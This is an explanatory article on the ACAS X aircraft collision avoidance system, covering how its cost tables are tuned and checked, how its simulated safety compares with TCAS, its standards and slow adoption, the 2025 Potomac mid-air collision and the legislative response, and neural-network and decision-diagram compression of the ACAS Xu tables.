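The block can also delay a reversal that a crew needs because the other crew is ignoring its RA or flying against it. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledged this trade-off and tested it. If both crews responded as expected, the block reduced the risk ratio from 0.0059 to 0.0033. If the crew of the aircraft without priority did not respond, the ratio was 0.0289 with the block and 0.0249 without it. This result contradicts their statement that the version with the block did better in every scenario. The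 increase in risk is modest, partly because the block is short. A ten-second block starting at the first RAs over Überlingen would have ended 26 seconds before the collision.

Small aircraft usually lack the equipment to send these messages, so the designers planned for them to coordinate through ADS-B broadcasts of their position.

#### More than one intruder

A table for two intruders would need at least three more quantities and would soon become too large. ACAS X therefore looks up the costs for each intruder separately and combines them before choosing an advisory, whereas TCAS chooses an RA for each intruder first.

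How the system combines the costs can change the result. Asmar and Kochenderfer give this invented example:

| | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intruder | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Second intruder | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Larger of the two | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs favours a climb, which is excellent against the second intruder but poor against the first. Comparing the larger cost in each column favours a descent, which is acceptable against both. Adding also counts the penalty for an alert once for each intruder, although the crew receives only one alert, and this can delay the advisory. The designers found that a distant aircraft could distort the choice, so the system counts only intruders that would cause an alert on their own.

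If one intruder is above and the other below, the system can tell the crew to level off between them. The table has no entry for this instruction, and the system calculates its cost from the costs of the single-intruder advisories.

### How designers tune the costs

Designers cannot derive the penalty for an alert from theory, so they choose a set of penalties, compute a table, simulate it, look for advice they dislike, and adjust the penalties. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of this process over 15 months, in preparation for a flight test in August 2013.

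The team measured each table's safety by its risk ratio in millions of simulated encounters based on nine months of American radar data. They measured its effect on normal traffic by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They also looked for advice that pilots might distrust, such as reversals and RAs to cross the intruder's altitude. A crossing can be the safest manoeuvre, but pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them. The team examined individual encounters by hand and used a cockpit simulator to check the timing. ACAS X had to perform at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

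The first three tables produced fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt traffic most. The designers therefore raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the one the RA would require. In the next six rounds, "level off", "do not climb" and "do not descend" replaced many of the climb and descend instructions.

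Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed tables for alert costs from 0 to 1 and plotted the probability of avoiding an NMAC against the probability of an alert. A regulator could use such a curve to choose the table with the fewest alerts at a required level of safety, or the safest table for an acceptable number of alerts. People still have to decide how many needless alerts are worth one avoided NMAC, but they can express that decision as an explicit number instead of spreading it over many rules.

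### Dependence on the model

A table computed from a wrong model can be optimal under that model and still give bad advice, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. In the toy case with one step left and h = 0, the table recommends an advisory on the assumption that 80% of crews respond. If only half did, the advisory would leave the probability of an NMAC at 0.5, the same as with no advisory, and would still add a penalty of 0.12.

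Kochenderfer and colleagues did not include approaches to closely spaced parallel runways in their model, and the ACAS X prototypes issued 38% more RAs than TCAS in those encounters. The remedy was a separate table for that operation. When one crew took two seconds longer to respond than assumed, the risk ratio more than doubled for a pair of ACAS X aircraft and rose by about a third for a pair with TCAS, though ACAS X still had the lower risk.

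The designers replied by testing their tables under conditions that differed from the model's assumptions. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed a table for random accelerations of 8 ft per second squared, then simulated it with accelerations from 0 to 15. More erratic aircraft caused more NMACs, as expected, but the table did better than TCAS throughout the range. It also did better than TCAS with a different model of aircraft movement based on radar recordings.

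They also changed the optimization to allow for errors in the model. At each step of the backward pass, the computer calculated the cost of each advisory under three levels of random acceleration and kept the highest. In the radar-based tests, this reduced the probability of an NMAC from 0.00088 to 0.00030, while the probability of an alert rose only from 93% to 96%.

These tests are good evidence that moderate errors in the model do not ruin the advice. However, they cannot cover behaviour missing from both the model and the tests, and Lincoln Laboratory was testing its own design. TCAS is also vulnerable to unmodelled behaviour, because its rules assume straight flight paths and a five-second response. ACAS X has the advantage that its assumptions are explicit, so if data show that one is wrong, designers can correct it and compute a new table without rewriting the rules.

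### Explaining the advice

An investigator can follow a TCAS decision through a series of thresholds, as the timing of the RAs over Überlingen shows, but the ACAS X table has millions of entries and no such steps. When the laboratory first proposed the method, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that engineers might not be able to understand the logic directly. Confidence in it would therefore have to rest on the soundness of the method that produced it, as well as on simulations and flight tests. They added that TCAS was less transparent than it seemed, since it contained rules whose justification had been lost.

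The designers offer two substitutes for readable rules. The first is to plot the best advisory for a slice of the table, such as every relative altitude and countdown when both aircraft are level. These plots revealed the delay that surprised the TCAS experts, and engineers could then work out the reason for it. The second is to recover the cost of each advisory at each second of an encounter. An investigator would see, for example, that a descend advisory was chosen because its cost was 0.012 and the alternative's was 0.013, but explaining that difference would mean going back to the model and the costs built into it.

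The other substitute is to check the whole table. A variant of the backward pass can keep the table's advice fixed and calculate the probability of an NMAC from each state. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos did this for all 8.7 million states of their 2011 table in eight seconds. Simulating each state would have taken 17 years, even at one minute each. The calculation shows where the system has difficulty preventing an NMAC, which a limited set of test encounters might miss. But it covers only the states in the grid, and its probabilities come from the same kind of model used to build the table, so it cannot reveal behaviour that the designers left out of the model.

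## Is ACAS X safer than TCAS, and where is it in use?

In simulations, fewer than half as many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) occur with ACAS X as with TCAS, and crews get far fewer alerts. The designers ran those simulations themselves and assumed that pilots respond correctly to every resolution advisory (RA). Regulators have approved the standards for the airliner version, but American rules do not yet require it. A collision near Washington in January 2025 exposed a limit of both systems, which do not tell crews to climb or descend when they are close to the ground.

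### Collision risk in simulation

In 2013 Holland and colleagues compared the ninth version of their ACAS X table with TCAS. They ran both systems through the same encounters from their model of American traffic, with the same measurement errors, the same standard pilot response, and only transponder data. Any difference in results therefore came from how the systems choose their advice.

The risk ratio was 0.036 for TCAS and 0.0148 for ACAS X, which is 59% lower. The table converts the published ratios into NMACs per 10,000 encounters that would have ended in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system.

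| NMACs remaining | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved: the system failed to prevent them | 190 | 67 |
| Induced: the response to an RA caused them | 162 | 81 |
| Published total | 360 | 148 |

The two TCAS figures add up to 352, so the published numbers do not quite match. In the simulations, ACAS X halved the number of induced NMACs, those that would not have happened without the avoidance system, but they make up more than half of the NMACs that remain. A crew that obeys ACAS X is still much safer on average.

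These ratios are not comparable with the 0.02 that Lincoln Laboratory found for TCAS in European airspace, because the simulated traffic was different.

### Alerts, reversals and crossings

The figures for normal traffic come from the team's replays of real TCAS encounters that the FAA recorded in 21 busy areas around American airports. Holland and colleagues give some results as one value in their text and another in their summary, and the table includes both.

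| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| All alerts | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Alerts requiring a climb or descent | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% or 68% fewer |
| RAs to cross the intruder's altitude | 53% fewer |
| RAs that the system later strengthened | 6% more |

Much of the reduction in alerts comes from the American practice of letting airliners and business jets pass 500 ft above or below aircraft flying by sight. These encounters produced 51% of the TCAS alerts in the recorded data, and ACAS X issued 67% fewer alerts in them. If two level aircraft approach head-on near 8000 ft, TCAS issues an RA about 26 seconds before they pass, even when they are 500 ft apart in altitude. ACAS X issues no RA at that separation, and it alerts later than TCAS when the aircraft are closer in altitude.

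The first ACAS X table reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The designers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. This makes the advice steadier, but after one reversal ACAS X can't reverse again, even if the intruder changes direction. TCAS also allows only one reversal of this kind.

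Crossings fell similarly, from 54% more than TCAS with the first table to 53% fewer with the ninth. In nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS issued an alert to cross the intruder's altitude, ACAS X gave no alert. The team found that in many of these encounters the aircraft would have passed each other at a safe horizontal distance.

In one replayed encounter, an aircraft was descending while another, without TCAS, climbed towards it and then levelled off. TCAS told the descending crew to continue down through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, then to level off. ACAS X waited slightly longer and told the crew only to level off, which they were about to do anyway.

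ACAS X strengthens RAs slightly more often than TCAS because it starts with the mildest instruction that should work and strengthens it if the gap keeps shrinking. TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and then weakens it. It did this more than 9200 times in the replayed encounters, compared with 14 for ACAS X. Avoiding these changes is useful because pilots often overlook a weakened RA. But a mild first instruction relies more on the crew responding to a second one, and the European radar data suggest that crews mostly keep to their first reaction.

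### How far the results carry over

The weakest assumption in the comparison is the standard pilot response, which few real crews match. ACAS X kept its advantage in the earlier tests with a slower crew, so it would probably still be safer than TCAS in service, but the 59% figure may not hold.

At a public hearing in July 2025, Wes Olson of Lincoln Laboratory said that ACAS X also handles unexpected manoeuvres better. FlightGlobal suggested that this might have helped in the 2001 near-collision over Japan, when a crew flew against its RA. This is plausible but unproven, since the designers optimized the published prototypes without modelling pilots who fly against their RAs.

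The results for European airspace are less certain. Holland and colleagues used a European encounter model as an additional safety check, but their published figures are all American. The largest American reduction in alerts involved 500 ft visual separation, which European controllers rarely use, so most of that reduction would disappear in Europe. For level-offs 1000 ft from another aircraft, the usual source of needless alerts in Europe, ACAS X reduced alerts by 55% or 71% in the American recordings, depending on which of the two published values is right. It also issued 82% fewer alerts in Class A, the high-altitude airspace where controllers separate all traffic and which most resembles European airline operations. A large reduction in Europe is likely, but its size can't be determined from these data.

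#### Flight tests

The FAA ran flight tests to check whether the equipment behaved as the simulations predicted. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), the FAA flew a prototype of the airliner version in more than 120 encounter scenarios in 2013. In 2014 it tested the drone version with NASA and the manufacturer General Atomics, and an unmanned aircraft carried out a coordinated avoidance manoeuvre automatically for the first time.

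Tests of this size cannot confirm the difference in safety. Even if all 120 scenarios would otherwise have ended in an NMAC, the simulated risk ratios predict about four failures with TCAS and two with ACAS X. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The laboratory's claim of a 59% lower risk is based on the simulations.

### Versions, standards and approval

The designers planned from the start to produce several versions for different aircraft, all able to coordinate with one another and with TCAS.

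| Version | Intended use | Main difference | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | Interrogates transponders like TCAS and also uses ADS-B | Standards approved; operation permitted in the US and Europe |
| ACAS Xo | Special operations, such as closely spaced parallel approaches | Uses a separate table for an aircraft the crew selects, and Xa for all others | Standard shared with Xa |
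| ACAS Xu | Larger drones | Can issue turns and respond automatically | Standard published; flight tests continue |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Suited to small aircraft that fly low and slowly | Standard published |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Suited to the way helicopters fly | In development |

An early plan also included ACAS Xp, a cheaper version for light aircraft and helicopters that would only receive ADS-B broadcasts. The current helicopter work is called ACAS Xr.

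RTCA, an American organisation that writes technical standards for avionics, published the standard for Xa and Xo as DO-385 in 2018. It published DO-386 for Xu in 2020 and DO-396 for sXu in 2022. In January 2026, Caleb Wagner, an investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), confirmed that the FAA had approved the Xa standards. His presentation, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), listed Xr as still under development. FlightGlobal reported the same month that American and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace, but named no airline using it.

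Adoption has been slower than the designers hoped. In 2015 Lincoln Laboratory expected more than 30,000 airliners and freighters to receive Xa after the standard came out. The FAA did not plan to require it. In *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, prepared for the FAA's TCAS office, Castle (2012) expected airlines to install ACAS X voluntarily because it would allow operations that TCAS disrupts with needless alerts. But an airline with a working TCAS meets the legal requirement and would have to pay for a replacement. In 2026 the NTSB was still asking the FAA to require Xa on new airliners and have older ones refitted.

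The case for adopting ACAS X is stronger for drones, which have no pilot on board to look out for other traffic. In April 2026 AVweb, an aviation news site, reported that Reliable Robotics had completed test flights of a detect-and-avoid system built around ACAS X, under an FAA contract. The company flew around Hollister Municipal Airport in California to examine how the system's behaviour changes as an aircraft moves from open airspace into the traffic near an airport. It gave its data to the RTCA committees to help them write future standards.

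### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, about half a mile southeast of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three crew of the helicopter died.

The jet was approaching runway 1 when the tower controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, according to NTSB (2026) testimony to the Senate. The helicopter was following a published route along the river, close to the approach to runway 33. Its crew were using night vision goggles and had taken responsibility for keeping clear of the jet by sight.

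The NTSB released its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), on 17 February 2026. According to AVweb, investigators found that the FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach path and had failed to act on data and repeated warnings about the danger. The tower had combined the helicopter and airport control positions during a busy period, which increased the controller's workload. A blocked radio transmission kept the helicopter crew from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The crew believed they had the traffic in sight. They were also flying above the route's published altitude.

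The failures therefore began long before either aircraft needed a collision avoidance system. An Army investigation similarly found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", as quoted in Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

#### What TCAS did and what ACAS X would have done

The jet had TCAS II, and the helicopter had no integrated system to warn of traffic. TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory (TA) about 20 seconds before the collision, which matches its threshold near the ground. It issued no resolution advisory (RA) because it blocks all RAs below 1100 ft above the ground in a climb and below 900 ft in a descent, limits the NTSB calls inhibits. Wagner concluded that TCAS had worked as designed.

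Investigators then simulated the accident with other equipment. The table shows their results alongside the warning times for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can alert pilots to nearby traffic.

| Equipment | First warning before impact | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, as flown | About 20 s | – |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, present inhibits | About 28 s | – |
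| ACAS Xa on the jet, RAs allowed down to 300 ft | – | More than 90% |
| Prototype ACAS Xr on the helicopter | 73 s | More than 50% |
| ADS-B In alert on the jet | 59 s | – |
| ADS-B In alert on the helicopter | 48 s | – |

Xa would have warned the jet's crew eight seconds earlier than TCAS but, with the same inhibits, would not have issued a climb instruction. Neal Suchy, who managed the FAA's TCAS programme, confirmed this at the NTSB hearing. With only a TA, the crew would still have had to find the helicopter by eye, at night while landing.

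The prototype Xr would have given the helicopter's crew a much longer warning. They thought they could already see the jet, and an alert 73 seconds before impact might have prompted them to check, unless they assumed it was for the aircraft they were watching. The published reduction of more than 50% combines the effect of early warnings with that of any instructions to manoeuvre. Suchy stressed that the improvement required no change to the jet's equipment.

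The TCAS display would have done little to show the jet's crew where the helicopter was heading, because most TCAS displays use symbols that do not point in the direction of flight. The NTSB recommended directional symbols and spoken alerts that give the traffic's position, such as "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending". The aircraft's own equipment generates these alerts, so they avoid the mirror-image error that Nielsen probably made before the Überlingen collision.

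### Should RAs continue closer to the ground?

The inhibits leave a crew without RAs at the end of every landing. A jet descending at 700 ft per minute from 900 ft has no RAs for about 77 seconds. With a 300 ft limit, it would be without them for only about 26 seconds. During this period, the rule that an RA takes priority over the controller has no effect. The crew can rely only on the controller and their own eyes, and neither prevented the Potomac collision.

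The NTSB's simulated reduction of more than 90% is a strong argument for a lower limit, but it measures only the benefit in a dangerous encounter and leaves out the harm from extra RAs during normal landings. A crew that receives a needless climb RA at 500 ft has to abandon the landing, which sends the aircraft back into busy airspace and adds to the controller's work. With a lower limit, crews could also receive false RAs closer to the ground, a concern at an airport where counter-drone tests set off false TCAS alerts in March 2025.

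The ground also limits which RAs are possible. At 1500 ft per minute, an aircraft descending from 300 ft would reach the ground in 12 seconds, and TCAS assumes that the crew needs five seconds to react. An RA at low altitude would therefore have to be an instruction to climb, level off or stop descending. A jet with its flaps and landing gear extended may climb slowly, and an aircraft below it, as the helicopter was, can do little more than stay low.

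ACAS X might make a lower limit more practical because it issues fewer needless alerts than TCAS. But the evidence for this reduction is weakest around smaller airports. In Class D airspace, which surrounds smaller airports with control towers, Holland and colleagues found a reduction of only 25%, compared with 74% around the busiest airports. Their recordings came from TCAS as it operates today, so they contain no RAs from below its current limit. Designers would need simulations based on ordinary landings, including landings beside other aircraft and near helicopter routes.

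The NTSB recommended that the FAA first study whether Xa's limits for both TAs and RAs can safely be lowered and, if they can, require airliners to have ACAS X with the lower limits. Studying the limits first is sensible because the existing simulations show how many collisions the change could prevent but not how many landings it would interrupt.

Equipping helicopters with Xr avoids part of this problem because it leaves the jet's inhibits unchanged. The NTSB asked RTCA to finish the Xr standard and the FAA to require Xr for all rotorcraft in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest American airports. Fitting the equipment would take years, and Xr could not protect a jet from a helicopter that did not carry it.

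### The argument over legislation

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Congress has mostly debated ADS-B In. American rules already require most aircraft in busy airspace to have ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but they don't require ADS-B In. Like a TA, an ADS-B In alert warns pilots without telling them what manoeuvre to make.

The helicopter's crew were flying without ADS-B Out. In *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, Funk (2026) attributed this to security concerns, although the helicopter was on a training flight. A receiver on the jet could therefore have picked up the helicopter's position only through a ground station that relays traffic information, so the rules for military aircraft matter as much as those for airliners.

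#### ROTOR and ALERT

In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 wherever ADS-B Out is already mandatory. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), the Pentagon then withdrew its support, and in early 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House of Representatives.

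The House preferred its own bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB criticised the February 2026 version because it required some aircraft only to be "capable" of receiving ADS-B signals and left much of the detail to a committee that would negotiate the rules. For ACAS X, the bill set up a similar committee to recommend which aircraft should have Xa. It also directed the FAA to work with the standards organisation to complete the Xr standard, but the proposed requirement for helicopters covered only civil aircraft, so the Black Hawk over the Potomac would have been exempt.

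A House committee approved the revised bill 62 to 0 in March. The new version allowed portable receivers as an alternative and set a deadline no later than the end of 2031. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reported that the NTSB now accepted the wording. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, did not. It wanted airliners to have a full set of ADS-B In systems for traffic awareness, alerting and collision avoidance. The House passed the bill in April.

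Portable receivers make the requirement affordable for private pilots. They can warn of traffic but do not issue coordinated RAs, so the union's objection is reasonable for airliners.

#### From September to December 2026

While Congress negotiated, the FAA could have acted on the recommendations itself. In September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). The FAA had not said whether it would propose a rule on ADS-B In. It had issued a directive intended to keep aeroplanes and helicopters apart. It was also reviewing helicopter routes in six large cities and had finished reviewing those in four others.

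On 17 November, senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that the House and Senate had agreed in principle on a deal. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that civil aircraft would need ADS-B In wherever they already need ADS-B Out. Negotiators had not yet agreed on military aircraft, and AviationPros reported in *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* that no bill text was ready. Cruz wanted Congress to pass the law before the end of the year.

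The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report on the airport the next day, summarised in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026). The committee found that the FAA had not consistently used the safety information it had to identify new hazards, and that the Army's risk assessment before the flight had not explicitly listed a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. It recommended that Congress allow no additional flights at the airport until the FAA has assessed the airport's safety and capacity.

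The committee also gave priority to fitting light aircraft with existing traffic-alerting technology while developers work on more capable collision avoidance systems for helicopters and larger aeroplanes. This order matches the state of the technology, since ADS-B receivers are already on sale and Xr still lacks a finished standard. Pilots would therefore get more information first, and instructions to manoeuvre at low altitude later, if at all. A second report will examine earlier close calls involving military aircraft.

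In late November, after the Army proposed restarting helicopter training flights near the airport as early as 1 December, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that 47 of the recommendations were still open. Fox 5 DC quoted her in *Army's plan to resume DCA helicopter training flights sparks concerns*. Lawmakers objected to the proposal, and the Army postponed the flights. According to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, the Army now hopes to resume them in January 2027, but as of 1 December the FAA had not received a formal request. Congress had not yet decided what equipment the helicopters would have to carry or switch on.

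## Can a neural network replace the ACAS X lookup tables?

Researchers have compressed the turn advisories of ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, into neural networks that need about a thousandth of the memory. In simulated encounters, the networks were about as safe as the table they replaced, though they do not always choose the same advisory. Certified ACAS Xu logic uses lookup tables instead, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

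### Why the table for turns is so large

The airliner tables reduce the horizontal situation to a countdown, which works only for vertical advisories. A turn changes the horizontal paths, so the ACAS Xu table for turns has to include the whole horizontal geometry. It describes an encounter with seven quantities:

| Quantity | Number of values in the certified tables |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 41 |
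| Direction to the intruder, relative to own heading | 39 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | 39 |
| Own speed | 12 |
| Intruder's speed | 12 |
| Time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | 10 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |

The time until loss of vertical separation represents the whole vertical situation, and it is zero if the aircraft are already at the same altitude. It differs from the tau of TCAS, which is the time until closest approach.

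For each state, the table holds a score for each of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no turn. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3 degrees per second. Even a strong turn takes 30 seconds to change the heading by 90 degrees, so ACAS Xu has to advise turns early.

The first six numbers in the table multiply to about 90 million states, and the five previous advisories raise the total to 449 million. Each state has five scores, so the equipment has to store about 2.2 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they would take 4.5 GB. This is close to the 4.7 GB total of the five published tables, which are 944 MB each and cover one previous advisory each. Adding another quantity with ten values would raise the storage needed to about 45 GB.

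In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) worked on an earlier prototype with 120 million states. Its table held 600 million scores, which took up more than 2 GB at four bytes each. The table was originally hundreds of gigabytes, but the designers had already shrunk it 180-fold by removing states where the scores changed smoothly.

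The full table takes up two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft equipment, though not for a modern computer. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a smaller version that would run on existing units, and estimated that anything under 120 MB would fit. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) gives 512 MB as the memory of a recent flight management computer, which is far too little for the full table.

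Ordinary file compression does not help, because the equipment would have to unpack the whole table into memory before using it. Earlier methods that exploited repeated blocks and symmetry did not save enough space. Julian and colleagues tried decision trees, which group states and store one set of scores per group. With up to 100 MB of storage, the trees still chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states.

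### Replacing the table with a formula

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, or parameters. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. During training, a computer compares the network's outputs with the correct values and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

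The network's inputs are the quantities that describe the encounter, and its outputs are the five scores. The equipment stores only the network's parameters and calculates the scores when it needs them.

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and about 600,000 parameters. It occupied 2.4 MB, and training took four days on four graphics processors. The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the 120 million states, or about 2.4 million.

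#### Keeping the best advisory first

The network has to reproduce the scores as well as the choice of advisory, because the equipment needs the scores to account for uncertain measurements and multiple intruders. But the best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error can reverse their order.

Suppose that the table's two best scores in some state are −1.0 for weak left and −1.1 for strong left. (In these papers a higher score is better, the reverse of the costs used for the airliner tables.) Two networks each miss both scores by 0.1:

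| | Weak left | Strong left | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | −1.0 | −1.1 | – |
| Network A | −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.02 |
| Network B | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.02 |

Network A gives the wrong advisory and network B gives the right one, but both have the same squared error, the usual measure. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which adds an extra penalty when the network underestimates the best advisory's score or overestimates another's. Network A makes both errors, and network B makes neither. The extra factor is four times as large for the best advisory, to balance the four other advisories in each state.

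With the ordinary loss, the network matched the table's choice in only 72–74% of the states where the table calls for a turn. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%. Disagreement across all states was lower, at 2%, because the table's choice in most states is "clear of conflict".

#### Why there are 45 networks

The single network was about 50 times slower than a table lookup. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, and older avionics would be slower. The system must handle up to 30 intruders, each with several possible positions, so it may need hundreds of evaluations within the one second between advisories.

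Julian and colleagues tried removing the least important 60% of the network's weights, but the errors doubled and the time saved would still have been too small.

They then split the table into 45 parts, one for each pairing of the five previous advisories with nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Each part got its own small network, which computes five scores from the other five quantities. The equipment runs only the network that matches the current situation, which made the networks slightly faster than the table. Training each network took about two hours.

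The 2018 paper describes layers of 45 units, but later researchers have used a set of networks with six hidden layers of 50 units. Each has 13,305 parameters: 300 in the first hidden layer, 2,550 in each of the next five, and 255 in the output layer. The 45 networks together have about 599,000 parameters, which again take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

### Safety in simulation

The first 45 networks were less safe than the table. Julian and colleagues found and corrected two causes, then compared each version with the table in 10 million simulated encounters that included sensor errors. A split advisory occurs when the system announces "clear of conflict" too early and has to alert again.

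| Version | NMACs per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After removing a sudden jump in the scores | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After training for in-flight penalties | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The jump came from a penalty in the table that discourages ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4000 ft of each other. The score for "clear of conflict" was about zero just outside that region and −15 or lower inside it. A network's output changes continuously, so it reproduced the jump poorly, and trying to fit it made the scores elsewhere less accurate. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the equipment calculate it from the encounter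 geometry instead.

The other cause was that the asymmetric loss widened the gap between scores, which could make a penalty too small to change the advice. ACAS X adds some penalties in flight, for example to stop a strong turn from weakening too early. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 on weak left lowers its score in the table to −1.2, so the table switches to strong left. In network B, the penalized score is −1.1, still better than strong left's −1.2, so the advice does not change. The remedy was to work out the best advisory with the penalties included and train the networks to rank that advisory first.

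The final networks had 21 fewer NMACs than the table, a 1.4% difference that could well be due to chance. They reversed their advice more often. Compression does not appear to have reduced safety in these simulations. The study had FAA funding and an author from Lincoln Laboratory, so it was not an independent test.

### Where the networks and the table disagree

The networks can differ from the table both at its grid points and between them. Differences at the grid points are easy to find, because a computer can evaluate the networks at each one and compare the results with the table.

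Between grid points, there are no exact scores to compare a network's scores with. The ACAS Xu table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, so its advice can change abruptly halfway between two points, while a network's scores change gradually. Julian and colleagues think this smoothness explains why the networks sometimes did better. In one encounter, the networks alerted seven seconds before the table did and avoided an NMAC. In another, they avoided one by advising a turn in the opposite direction from the table's.

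Because the table is itself an approximation, a network's advisory can differ from the table's without being worse. But a developer who wants approval for a network has to show how it behaves for every possible input, and agreement with the table at the grid points does not establish that. In a simplified public version of the system, neighboring grid points are up to 8000 ft apart. Between such points, a network could in principle give bad advice that no comparison with the table would reveal, so researchers have turned to mathematical proof.

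The 45 networks became a standard test case for methods of proving facts about neural networks, and as a result are much better known than the system they came from. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who introduced one such method in *Reluplex* (2017), describe the networks as an early prototype. Bak and Tran, who found near mid-air collisions in simulation even with perfect sensors and instant responses, also describe them this way in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022).

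Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the certified tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it was a turn, far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported.

Most of the gap probably arises because the networks were trained on a prototype table but compared with the certified ones. The prototype had about a quarter as many states as the certified tables, and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation instead of ten. The low agreement is a good reason not to use these networks in place of the certified tables, but it does not show how well networks trained on the certified tables would do.

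### Two ways to keep the table's exact advice

In 2026, two groups published methods that reproduce a table's advisory at every grid point. Boniol and colleagues, in Toulouse, use binary decision diagrams. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, use Safety Nets, which combine a neural network with a small table of its mistakes. Safety Net sizes are in MiB, a unit about 5% larger than the MB.

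| Method | What it reproduces | Size | Wrong advisories at grid points | Average time on a desktop computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 neural networks | Early prototype, turns | 2.4 MB | About 2% for the single large network | 1.6 µs |
| Binary decision diagrams | Certified tables, turns | 11.9 MB | None | 0.45 µs |
| Safety Net, horizontal | Simplified research version, turns | 4.76 MiB | None | 20 µs |
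| Safety Net, vertical | Simplified research version, climbs and descents | 222.83 MiB | None | 46 µs |

The Safety Net times were measured on a different computer, but all of these methods are fast enough for a system that updates once a second.

#### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores a function as a series of yes-or-no questions and merges branches that lead to the same answers. For the rule "y, and either x or z", a full tree that asks about x, then y, then z contains seven questions. Merging identical branches leaves four, and also asking about y first leaves only three, because a "no" to y makes the rule false whatever x and z are.

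Boniol and colleagues number the values of each quantity in the ACAS Xu table in binary, which gives 30 yes-or-no questions for each state. Neighbouring values differ in only one binary digit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this numbering lets more branches merge. The order of the questions matters even more at this scale. For one table, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638.

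The questions about the time until loss of vertical separation came last in that order, which suggests that this quantity influences the advice less than the others do. Boniol and colleagues therefore doubt that it was the best quantity for splitting the neural networks.

The five diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each table. Much of that saving comes from storing only the best advisory for each state, without the scores. A plain list of the best advisories, at three bits per state, would take about 34 MB per table, 12 to 19 times the size of the diagrams. The group turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of code and checked the code against every table entry.

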